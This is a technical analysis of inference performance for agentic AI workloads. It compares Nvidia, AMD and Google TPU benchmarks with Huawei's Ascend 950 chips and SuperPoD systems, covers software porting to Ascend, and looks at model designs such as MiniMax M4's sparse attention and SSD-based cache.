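In AgentX's DeepSeek V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in a hundred had more than 675,000 input tokens.

Nvidia measured the Rubin result itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The 30-fold lead over the GB300 probably depends heavily on the speed chosen, because 160 tokens per second is demanding for a GB300 running such a large model. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) found that engineering samples of Rubin were only 5.4 times as productive per megawatt as the GB200 on an older model, DeepSeek R1. The GB200 is weaker than the GB300, so Rubin's lead over it should have been larger, all else equal. Rubin's software has improved since then, which may explain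 some of the difference.

The GB300's lead over Hopper is better documented. Nvidia reports that the GB300 achieves up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX. On AA-AgentPerf, Forkast gives a ratio of roughly 20 at 20 tokens per second per user, while Nvidia gives up to 20 for the strictest tier. The ratio is only a rough guide because these two figures are for very different speeds, and the lead should vary with speed.

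On MiniMax M3, a smaller Chinese model, ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the GB200 and GB300 racks. Quilici and colleagues attribute this to a routing program that could not keep up with many long sessions and to a lack of software tuned to spread this model over more GPUs. A supplier whose main strength is a very large connected system could have the same problems.

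AMD's results help in judging Ascend's chances, because AMD is also trying to overcome Nvidia's lead in software. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X was close to the B200 and B300 when few agents shared it, but it fell behind with many agents, even though it has 1.5 times the B200's memory. On Qwen3.5 397B, with SGLang on both sides, Nvidia performed more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding work on short, single requests and neglecting long sessions. They also found that AMD's version of vLLM, another open-source engine, copied caches from server memory so inefficiently that none of AMD's best MiniMax M3 results used that memory. A chip with good specifications can therefore do badly in an agent test even if it does well in a chatbot test.

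The comparable public figures for Google's TPU come from fixed-length requests. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares the TPUv7 with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B in FP8, without speculative decoding. At 20 tokens per second per user, the TPUv7 processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, against 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300. Nvidia had higher throughput at most per-user speeds, and the TPU's main advantage was a lower cost per token. With 256 simultaneous requests, the mean wait for the first token was 5.4 seconds on the TPU, 3.75 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. Nvidia's chips also lead in FP4, which the TPUv7 does not support natively. SemiAnalysis planned to publish agent results for the TPU later in the year.

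### How fast software moves the baseline

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, a B200 system running vLLM generated about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt at 50 tokens per second per user. By June 5, it generated nearly 500,000 on the same hardware. At Shan and colleagues' figure of 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, throughput rose from about 650 to almost 1,100 tokens per second per GPU.

Weaker software has more room to improve. AMD's MI355X started at 20 tokens per second per GPU on the same model, and 2.4 per user. Within 26 days, engineers had replaced slow general-purpose code and switched from 8-bit to 4-bit expert weights. The chip then reached 2,256 tokens per second per GPU, for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Despite this 110-fold gain in throughput per GPU, each user received only 9.4 tokens per second, which was still too slow for a developer waiting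 on an agent.

Software updates can change rankings quickly. Until August 21, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar for complete DeepSeek V4 Pro requests in AgentX. Improvements to vLLM then put the B200 ahead.

EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single agent running the model on a GB300 rack went from 596 to 848 output tokens per second in about a month, a gain of 42%. The rack's configuration stayed the same, so better software is the most likely cause, but two readings do not prove it. They also measure only the speed of one agent, not the rack's total output when it serves many agents. Another low-latency test, which used a compiler from the cloud company Together AI, reached 1,205 tokens per second.

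doubleAI reported a similar jump in total output. In its own AgentX tests of the model, its engine reached three times vLLM's peak throughput on B200 GPUs. With 128 agents, each one received complete answers about twice as fast as with vLLM, and nine out of ten requests got their first token within about 0.2 seconds. The company also says its B200 results beat every published GB300 result on up to four GPUs. If so, software made up for a whole hardware upgrade, at least for this model on a small number of chips. doubleAI has an interest in the result, but its estimate of the hardware's limit suggests that such gains cannot continue for long. Between 64 and 256 agents, its engine was already within about 10% of the maximum it calculated for the B200.

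This means the baseline for a non-US supplier keeps changing. An Ascend result from November may beat a B200 result from June and still lose to the same B200 running November's software. A poor result in a chip's first weeks is also weak evidence about the hardware, as AMD's progress on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows.

### A checklist for comparisons

Six questions catch most misleading comparisons:

- **Do both systems run the same model, in the same number format, and answer correctly?** For over a week after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine ran the model without crashing but corrupted its calculations. In another case, a fault in how SGLang moved caches between machines left only 2 of 128 answers correct in a test with 127,500 shared tokens. A test that measured only speed could have missed both faults.
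- **Do users get the same output speed, and how long do they wait for the first token?** A peak throughput without these figures could come from a setting that no interactive product would use.
- **Is the cache hit rate the same?** On one AgentX trace with 48 agents, a fix to AMD's ATOM engine raised the hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45%. The chip and the traffic were the same, but the amount of prefill fell by about 96%.
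- **Did someone run the test, or calculate the result?** It also matters who tuned each side and whether customers can get the same software. Nvidia's Rubin configurations in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* use patches or tuning that are not public, while a GB300 entry for the same model uses public software.
- **Is the result per chip, per rack, per megawatt or per dollar?** According to doubleAI, when prefill and decode run on separate GPUs, the InferenceX site divides output by the decode GPUs alone. This makes throughput per GPU look 1.4 to 2.5 times higher than if all the GPUs counted.
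- **Which Nvidia generation is the comparison with, and how well did the testers tune it?** Nvidia reports that the GB300 delivers roughly 80 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But Quilici and colleagues note that neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers had concentrated on tuning the older chips for K3. A headline that a new accelerator "beats Nvidia" may refer to an H200 in this condition.

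### A calculation reported as a result

快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) reports a foreign internet user's calculation of how efficiently Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 would run Kimi K3. The user relied on the 950DT's specifications, and according to the article, nobody had run an actual test. A Chinese technology news site published the article in July 2026 under a headline saying that the 950DT outperformed the B300. Chinese operators had only just begun to install the 950DT, and buyers abroad could not get it.

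The claimed advantage was in tokens per watt. A chip can score higher than another on that measure while producing fewer tokens, so the calculation, even if correct, did not support such a broad headline.

Such calculations can estimate upper limits, but they require an assumption about how much of its theoretical speed a system will reach, which is especially hard to guess for K3. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, enough to fill ten 144 GB 950DT cards before the system stores any caches. The system's speed would therefore depend heavily on the network between the cards and the software that divides the work among them.

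K3's performance on US chips has depended heavily on software. The model does not fit on one eight-GPU B200 server. Until recently, vLLM could not use speculative decoding when it split the model into groups of layers on different GPUs, and the B200 performed much worse than the MI355X. The MI355X handled short, single requests from the day of K3's release, but in the first week its vLLM software was unusable for long sessions with many turns.

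## Huawei's Ascend chips and large connected systems

Huawei competes with Nvidia by connecting many weaker chips so closely that they work as one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD and Chinese media call a supernode. The chips are accelerators called neural processing units (NPUs). Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explains the approach in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He expects mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei has to build its systems from the chips it can get.

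### CloudMatrix384

In March 2025 Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which joins up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei's cloud division offers it to customers as CloudMatrix384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, June 2025) describes how engineers from Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek-R1 on it. The system in the paper has 384 NPUs and 192 CPUs, and a network called Unified Bus lets each of them exchange data directly with any other.

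The software divides the machine into separate pools for prefill, decode and caching. Every NPU can read the shared cache at the same speed, wherever the data is stored, so the scheduler can send a request to any free NPU. This helps agents, whose sessions otherwise lose much of their cache when they move to another group of servers.

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer. The engineers spread the experts over 320 dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside the chips, with one expert on each die. The routed experts fill 256 dies, and the other 64 hold copies of the shared expert and of the busiest routed experts. Each 910C contains two dies, so the model runs on 160 chips. The engineers also converted the model to 8-bit integers, and they report accuracy comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

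| Stage | Time per output token | Output speed per user | Tokens per second per NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | – | – | 6,688 |
| Decode | Under 50 ms | At least 20 tokens per second | 1,943 |
| Decode | Under 15 ms | At least 67 tokens per second | 538 |

Making each user's output 3.3 times as fast reduced the system's decode throughput by 72%. Multiplying throughput by time per token shows that each NPU served about 97 requests at once at the slower setting and about eight at the faster one. The batch shrank to a twelfth, but the time per token fell only to about a third, because part of each step takes the same time however many users there are. A straight line through the two results puts that fixed part at roughly 12 milliseconds, which would cover reading the weights and exchanging data between chips. If that is right, even a nearly empty machine would give each user only about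 85 tokens per second.

For the forty-turn task with 500 output tokens per turn, decode alone would take about 1,000 seconds at the slower setting and 300 at the faster one. At the faster setting, the operator would need 3.6 times as many NPUs to produce the same total output. Real agents would also get lower throughput than the tests showed at either setting, because the tests used prompts and caches of about 4,000 tokens, while the median Copilot call has 68,000.

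Zuo and colleagues report that their system beat published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800 in tokens per second per TFLOPS (a trillion calculations per second of rated computing speed). This measures how well the software uses the chip, so it doesn't show which chip produces more tokens.

### Two chips for two stages

The current Ascend 950 generation has two chips, built on the same silicon but packaged with different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, which depend more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth, so it uses a cheaper memory called HiBL 1.0. The 950DT is for decode and training and uses a faster memory called HiZQ 2.0. Huawei designed both types of memory itself.

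The table gives the manufacturers' ratings. One PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS. The Nvidia figures exclude the doubled speed that the company quotes for matrices with many zeros.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia GB300, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 computing speed | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 4.5 PFLOPS | 5 PFLOPS |
| FP4 computing speed | 1.56–2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 9 PFLOPS | 15 PFLOPS |
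| Memory type | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 | HBM3E | HBM3E |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB | Up to 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Links to other accelerators | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

Nvidia's GB300 has twice the memory and memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT, but five times its FP8 speed and more than seven times its FP4 speed. Huawei is therefore further behind Nvidia in prefill than in decode. Its chip-to-chip links are slightly faster than Nvidia's.

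The 950PR's slower arithmetic matters most when an agent loses its cache and its context must be reprocessed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill, with about two operations per parameter, so reprocessing 100,000 tokens takes at least 1.6 quadrillion operations. At their full FP8 ratings, one 950PR would need 1.6 seconds and one GB300 GPU would need 0.3 seconds. Both would take longer in practice, though an operator can split the work among several chips.

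The 950's gains over the 910C are in the number formats it supports and in its links, which Xu says have 2.5 times the bandwidth. It can also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth when a program needs small, scattered pieces of data. But it is not faster in every respect, since Zuo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply that the 910C is rated at about 1.5 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations per second, which is more than the 950's rating in FP8.

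Xu's chip specifications do not include power consumption. Nvidia rates the B200 at up to 1,000 watts and each GPU in the GB300 at up to 1,400.

### Why published specifications differ

Published figures for the Ascend 950PR's computing speed differ. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and Epoch AI both give 2 PFLOPS in FP4, the figure in Huawei's 2025 roadmap. But the first product with the chip, the Atlas 350 card launched in March 2026, delivers 1.56 PFLOPS, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*.

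Both figures can be right, because Huawei makes the 950PR in several versions. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports many variants of both 950 chips, with different core counts, memory stack heights and cache sizes, though some may exist only in simulation or for testing. Only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, while others have defects, run too slowly or use too much power. Huawei grades both the dies and the memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies, whereas Nvidia grades only the dies.

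This lets Huawei sell parts it would otherwise have to throw away, as it did with four grades of the older 910B. Two chips offered to a buyer as "950PR" can differ by more than a fifth in FP4 speed, and a benchmark result for one variant may not apply to another.

Shan and Patel tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 128 GiB of memory. It reported drawing 203 watts while idle. They measured memory delays with a pointer chase, in which each read supplies the address of the next, so the chip cannot start several reads at once. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work running in parallel, 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks, and 391 nanoseconds with 64. The chip has 56 vector cores, which handle calculations other than matrix multiplication, so the last eight blocks probably had to wait for a second round.

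Software that divides its work into 64 equal parts could therefore run about half as fast on this variant as on one with 64 vector cores. Comparing the delays from each core to the same memory addresses also revealed two groups of cores, matching the chip's two dies. These tests are independent evidence of how the chip is organised, but a latency test cannot confirm its rated computing speed or bandwidth.

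### The decode ceiling on the 950DT and GB300

The GB300 has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT, so its decode ceiling is twice as high for any model that fits on both. For example, Llama 3 70B's weights take up 70 GB at one byte per weight and fit on either chip. A 100,000-token session adds 32.8 GB of KV cache.

| Llama 3 70B on one accelerator | Ascend 950DT | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for one request with a very short context | 57 tokens per second | 114 tokens per second |
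| Ceiling for one session of 100,000 tokens | 39 tokens per second | 78 tokens per second |
| Sessions of that length that fit in memory | 2 | 6 |
| Ceiling for each session with that many running | About 30 tokens per second | About 30 tokens per second |
| Ceiling for all sessions together | 59 tokens per second | 180 tokens per second |

When the memory of both chips is full, each user gets the same speed on either one, because each chip needs 36 milliseconds to read its entire memory once. But the GB300 serves three times as many users, because the model's weights take up only a quarter of its memory, compared with almost half of the 950DT's. Real speeds would be lower on both chips.

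A model that reads less data can make up for slower memory. MiniMax claims that its M4 model reaches 1,589 tokens per second per Huawei Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models reach on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The comparison involves different models, so it does not show that the two chips are equally fast.

On paper, two 950DTs have the memory and bandwidth of one GB300 GPU. To replace it, they would have to split one copy of the weights between them and exchange results in every layer. Replacing a whole rack of 72 GPUs would take 144 Huawei chips, so Huawei's approach depends on the network connecting its chips.

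### How the Atlas 950 connects its cards

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is built from cabinets that each hold 64 NPUs and 16 CPUs on thin modules that plug directly into one another (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). Electrical connections link the NPUs within a cabinet, and optical fibre links the cabinets.

Xu explains that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, while fibre reaches further but is less reliable. Huawei redesigned the optical parts and the communication protocol, and says its links now span more than 200 metres. In the largest announced configuration, 128 computing cabinets hold 8,192 cards and another 32 cabinets hold network equipment. The links have a total bandwidth of about 16 PB/s, or 2 TB/s per card.

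Xu gives a latency of 2.1 microseconds. The machine Huawei exhibited in July 2026 has a round-trip time of 3 microseconds, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). The two figures may measure different things, but either would be low enough to spread a model over many cards. At 3 microseconds each, the 320 exchanges per token in Erdil's Llama example would take about 1 millisecond, although a complete exchange among many chips takes longer than one trip across the network.

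### What the network does for mixture-of-experts models

When a mixture-of-experts model has many users, each card has to read nearly all the weights it holds in every decode step. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. At one byte each, divided evenly over eight 950DTs, they come to 69 GB per card, which takes 17 milliseconds to read. This limits each user to 58 tokens per second, even before the cards read caches. If the weights are divided over 64 cards instead, each card holds 8.6 GB and reads it in 2.2 milliseconds. Each card also has 135 GB left for caches, up from 75 GB.

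Nvidia's racks benefit from the same effect. Shan and colleagues attribute the GB300's lead on DeepSeek V4 to its 72 connected GPUs, which keep traffic between experts on fast links. B200 servers have fast links between only eight GPUs and use a slower network beyond that.

The traffic is heavy because each layer sends every token to the cards that hold its experts and then collects the results. DeepSeek calculated in its V4 paper that overlapping this communication with computation could make these layers run up to 1.92 times as fast. Shan and colleagues infer that a program without this overlap must spend close to half its time in these layers on communication. The Ascend 950 has a separate engine that moves and adds up data while the main cores keep calculating. In a trace from 16 cards, the chips also computed the shared expert at the same time as the routed experts, without slowing them.

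Adding cards brings diminishing returns well before 8,192. With one routed expert per layer on each card, a single copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would occupy 384 cards, and cards beyond that would mostly hold more copies. A larger network can still help by letting those copies share caches. Sending the 32.8 GB cache of a Llama session over a 2 TB/s link would take 16 milliseconds, or 66 milliseconds if only a quarter of the bandwidth were available. Both are far below the 0.3-second limit for a fast first token. The network could therefore help most with models that have large caches and with agents whose sessions move between machines.

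### Space, power and failures

The full Atlas 950 needs 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres to deliver 16 EFLOPS in FP4 (one EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS). Peddie notes that Nvidia needs only five of its NVL144 racks, since renamed Vera Rubin NVL72, for 18 EFLOPS. Xu presents the comparison as a win because his system has 6.7 times the computing power of one NVL144 rack. But by his count it uses 56.8 times as many accelerators, so each delivers about an eighth as much. The space required may be manageable for an operator building a new data centre in the countryside, but it is a larger obstacle for a company with one existing server hall.

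Power is harder to compare, and the best evidence comes from the previous generation. CloudMatrix384 delivered 2.6 times less computing per watt than Nvidia's GB200 rack, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). One cause was its all-optical network, which used 14 transceivers per chip, or more than 5,000 per machine, to turn electrical signals into light and back.

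Huawei's figures for its next system show how much power optical modules can use. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that a new component will replace 48,000 optical modules in a 4,096-card system and save over 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per card. Huawei expects the change to double the time between failures and give 99.8% availability, which would mean about 17 hours of downtime a year.

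More cards and cables also mean more failures. 陶 cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1, in which a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per card, 8,192 cards would have about four interruptions a day, 1,024 cards would have one every two days, and 72 cards would have one a month. This is only a rough guide, because the hardware was different and one fault can stop a whole training run. In inference, a fault should affect only the copy of the model that uses the broken part, if the software can isolate it. At Meta's rate per card, a copy spread over 160 NPUs would then fail about every 13 days.

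Huawei says its optical links are 100 times more reliable than before and can detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. If so, many cable and module faults would not interrupt agents' sessions. Faults in the accelerators would still interrupt the sessions running on them, and an agent would have to reprocess its context unless another machine had a copy of the cache.

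### What customers have now

Huawei announced 8,192 cards as the system's maximum size and planned to offer that configuration in the fourth quarter of 2026. The machine exhibited in July had an eighth as many cards, 1,024 in 16 cabinets, and was rated at 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4. 凤凰网科技 also reports that it has 256 TB of shared memory address space. Its cards have only about 147 TB of HBM, so the rest is presumably CPU memory.

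In September, Huawei said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in large-scale commercial use, but did not specify the 8,192-card version. 董 reports in *华为全联接大会* that more than 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in service, but this is probably a mistake. 财经网 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both give that figure for SuperPoDs with the older 910C. It also fits the earlier counts for 910C systems, which rose from over 300 in September 2025 to over 750 in July 2026.

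The 950DT reached customers recently. Huawei planned to install it in its own cloud in August 2026 instead of the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). By December, DeepSeek was running V4.1 Flash in production on Ascend chips and had released the code it uses to do so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

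Most companies would need far fewer than 1,024 cards. Huawei also sells the Atlas 850E, an air-cooled system that fits standard cabinets in existing data centres and can expand to 96 cards. At that size, it could spread the experts of a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over 64 cards and leave the other 32 for prefill.

### The Ascend 960 plan

Huawei originally planned the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. In September 2026 it moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third. According to Tom's Hardware, the original specification was 2 PFLOPS in FP8, 4 PFLOPS in FP4 and 288 GB of memory with 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Xu promised only a doubling of bandwidth, which would make it 8 TB/s. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's FP4 speed will be twice what was expected, so Huawei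 may have raised another target since then.

If the 960DT meets the original specification, it will have as much memory as the GB300 and an equal or slightly higher decode ceiling. But its FP8 speed will be less than half the GB300's, and by then it will also have to compete with Nvidia's Rubin.

Huawei now plans a smaller connected system. In 2025, Xu announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with up to 15,488 cards and 30 EFLOPS in FP8. The version Huawei presented a year later has 4,096 cards and 8 EFLOPS. 董 reports that the air-cooled model is due in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled model in the fourth, so the 960DT chip should be ready at least a quarter before the first SuperPoD of its generation goes on sale.

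## Software and model designs that suit Ascend

A language model written in PyTorch can often run on Ascend with few code changes, but it may be much slower than the hardware allows. Most of an inference system's speed comes from code written for one family of chips, usually Nvidia's. A company that moves to Ascend has to replace this code or choose models that someone has already adapted. Model developers can also design a new model around Ascend's limits, as MiniMax did with M4.

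### What has to be rewritten

An operator is one of the calculations that make up a model, such as a matrix multiplication, and a kernel is the program that performs it on a chip. The torch_npu adapter connects PyTorch's standard operators to Huawei's kernels. It can't translate kernels that developers wrote directly in CUDA, which fast models use for attention, routing tokens to experts and low-precision arithmetic. Engineers have to rewrite these kernels for Ascend, which divides the work differently between its matrix and vector cores.

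Communication between chips needs similar work. Nvidia's communication library is NCCL, and Huawei's is HCCL. Both provide standard operations, such as adding up partial results from all the chips. Exchanging tokens between experts needs its own code, which is fast only if it suits the network connecting the chips.

The inference engine also has to manage memory differently. It divides each card's memory between weights, caches and temporary buffers, and stores caches in fixed-size blocks. A layout that suits one chip can waste bandwidth on another, since the older 910C fetches 512 bytes at a time and the 950 can fetch 128.

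Scheduling depends on the hardware too. The engine decides how many requests to run together, how to divide long prompts and which operations to overlap. It also records the sequence of operations for common batch sizes, so the CPU can start the whole sequence with one command. These recordings work differently on each platform.

Users still see much of this complexity. SGLang's instructions for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend cards set more than 30 environment variables, including different communication buffers for prefill and decode. The instructions also turn off 4-bit expert weights and several optimisations that use TileLang or DeepGEMM, two tools that DeepSeek relies on. An operator can copy these settings, but a different model or prompt length may need new ones.

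### Huawei's platform and DeepSeek's tools

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, includes a compiler, ready-made kernels and the HCCL library. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, but developers can avoid it by using torch_npu. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles*, Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source, and it has been recruiting Chinese laboratories and universities to contribute. Once CANN is open source, outsiders can fix faults and write missing kernels.

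Huawei's CANN software has a lot to catch up on, because CUDA has a two-decade head start. Developers optimise for the chips that most customers own, which leads more customers to buy those chips. Bruegel argues that China's protected market could sustain Huawei's software while it matures, since demand there does not depend on CANN being as good as CUDA. Europe has no such protected market, so buyers there would compare the two directly.

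On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for four tools that cover some of the hardest parts of porting a large model. TileLang is a programming language for describing calculations on small blocks of data, which a compiler turns into a kernel for a particular chip. DeepGEMM provides low-precision matrix multiplication, DeepEP handles the exchange of data between experts, and FlashMLA provides attention kernels. Models built like DeepSeek's benefit most. FlashMLA, for example, does little for a model with a different kind of attention.

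Most outside users would install an inference engine rather than work with these tools directly. They could use either SGLang, which supports Ascend, or vLLM with the vLLM-Ascend plug-in. Applications send requests to these engines the same way on any hardware, so a company would not have to rewrite its agents.

### What an outside user can run

SGLang publishes settings for popular open-weight models on Huawei's older A2 and A3 servers. The A3 uses the 910C. The table shows the settings most relevant to agents, with output speed calculated from the time per token. Each test generated about 1,000 output tokens.

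| Model | A3 cards | Input tokens | Time per output token | Output speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 64,000 | 20 ms | 50 tokens per second |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8 | 128,000 | 20 ms | 50 tokens per second |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32 | 128,000 | 26 ms | 38 tokens per second |
| GLM-5.1 | 48 | 128,000, with 90% from cache | 32 ms | 31 tokens per second |
| GLM-5.1 | 48 | 64,000, with 90% from cache | 45 ms | 22 tokens per second |

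A company with one eight-card server could therefore run MiniMax-M2.5 with long contexts at about the speed that Claude Code users get. However, the times exclude the wait for the first token, and the table does not show how many users shared the cards. The models are also at least one version behind their developers' latest.

For some models, the test settings are detailed enough to estimate throughput. SGLang's 32-card configuration for DeepSeek-R1 uses 16 cards for decode and serves up to 1,024 requests at once. At 50 milliseconds per token, that is about 20,500 tokens per second, or 1,280 per decode card. Engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow reported 1,943 per NPU at the same latency on CloudMatrix384, which uses the same generation of chips, so a user who copies the public settings would get about two thirds of their throughput. Part of the gap is probably due to CloudMatrix384 being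 a larger machine, which spread the model over 160 chips.

Configuration also greatly affects throughput on the same hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SGLang tests 16 cards with 800 simultaneous requests and eight cards with 160, both with a target of 50 milliseconds per token. This implies at most about 1,000 tokens per second per card with 16 cards and 400 with eight. The larger configuration runs prefill and decode on separate cards, while the smaller one runs both on the same cards.

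Running agents would require at least one change to the V4-Flash settings, which turn off cache reuse between requests. SGLang's tests used random text, which leaves nothing to reuse. Without reuse, the forty-turn task from earlier would require prefill for 2.05 million tokens instead of 100,000. The GLM-5.1 results suggest that SGLang can reuse caches on Ascend, but an operator would have to turn on reuse for V4-Flash and test the model again.

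### Models that ask less of the chip

An Ascend buyer can't increase a card's memory or bandwidth, but a model developer can reduce how much of them each token needs. The main methods relieve different weaknesses:

| Design choice | What it saves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters | Arithmetic for each token, and weight reads when few users share the system | All the weights must stay in memory |
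| Sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the context | Bandwidth and arithmetic for long contexts | The full cache must stay available |
| Compressed KV cache | Memory capacity, bandwidth and network traffic | The model may lose detail from its context |
| Low-precision numbers | Memory and bandwidth, and arithmetic if the chip supports the format | Rounding can reduce accuracy |
| Caches on SSDs | HBM capacity | SSDs are much slower than HBM |

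Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek designed the architecture, cache precision and deployment of V4.1-Flash together to reduce the load on HBM and SSDs. Cutting this load aggressively may cause errors that ordinary benchmarks miss, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists searching for such errors in real workloads as future work.

### How MiniMax M4 works

MiniMax's M4, released on December 3, 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them (2.4%) for each token. MiniMax gives limited HBM in China as a main reason for the design. It also wanted the model to run well on several families of chips, and has deployed it on Huawei's 950DT and on an accelerator from Alibaba's chip company.

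M4's attention mechanism is called MSA2. *MiniMax M4 출시* (박, 2026) summarises the technical report that describes it. In each of M4's 68 layers, a small index scores the earlier text in blocks of 16 tokens and selects 128 blocks. The main attention calculation then uses only those 2,048 tokens, however long the context is. The previous version also selected 2,048 tokens, but in blocks of 128, so it often included irrelevant text around a useful passage.

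MSA2 also shrinks the cache to a quarter of its previous size. In each layer, M4 stores one vector of 256 numbers per token and uses it as both key and value for all 128 attention heads (the parallel units that each look for different relationships in the text). At one byte per number, the main cache takes up

68 layers × 256 bytes = 17,408 bytes per token

A session of 100,000 tokens needs 1.74 GB, about a nineteenth of what Llama 3 70B needs but almost 20 times the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main cache.

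The savings in bandwidth are larger. For each output token, M4 would read 36 MB of selected blocks instead of the whole 1.74 GB cache. It also has to read the index, which stores 128 numbers for every four tokens in each layer. If each number takes one byte, the index for 100,000 tokens is 218 MB. M4 would then read about a seventh as much in total as it would without sparse attention, and most of that would be the index.

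M4 cannot delete the blocks it doesn't select, because it may need them for a later token. A companion system called MFlashKV keeps the full cache on SSDs. HBM holds the index, the first and most recent blocks of the session, and other blocks the model reads often. MFlashKV fetches individual blocks while the model generates text, instead of copying the whole cache back before a turn starts.

SSDs are slow, so M4 selects each layer's blocks two layers in advance. The accelerator requests the missing blocks and continues calculating while they arrive. At 100 tokens per second, with one token per pass through the model, two layers take about 0.3 milliseconds. An SSD typically needs around 0.1 milliseconds for a small read, so the data can arrive in time if the drive isn't overloaded. A block of 16 tokens takes up exactly 4,096 bytes in each layer, the size of one SSD page, so the drive doesn't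 read data the model won't use.

The number of reads is the harder problem. One output token uses 128 blocks in each of 68 layers, or 8,704 in total. Serving 16 users at 100 tokens per second each would require almost 14 million blocks per second, and even a fast SSD can deliver only a few million. MFlashKV therefore depends on finding most blocks in HBM. If HBM supplied 90%, the SSDs would have to deliver about 1.4 million blocks per second.

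MiniMax reports that M4 takes the same time per output token with SSDs as with the whole cache in HBM, and that Chinese-made SSDs cut the cost of storing the cache by about 99% (黄, 2026, *MiniMax开源MFlashKV*). This saving does not apply to the accelerators or to the weights, which stay in HBM. MiniMax open-sourced MFlashKV on December 7. Ascend's vector cores can start reads from SSDs in the same machine without going through the CPU, according to *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV* (杨, 2026).

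How much SSDs help depends on the workload. Suppose an operator spreads M4 over 128 of Huawei's 950DT cards at one byte per weight. Each card holds 21 GB of weights and has 123 GB left, enough for the main caches of 70 sessions with 100,000 tokens each. With 16 users per card, the system would not need SSDs for active sessions. At a million tokens per session, only seven sessions would fit on each card. MFlashKV therefore helps most with very long contexts, large batches and systems with few cards.

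### Did M4 match its rivals or beat them three to one?

M4 decodes 1,589 tokens per second per 950DT when each user receives 100 tokens per second, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026). Downing reports that M4 matches rival models on the GB300, but other reports give it a threefold lead.

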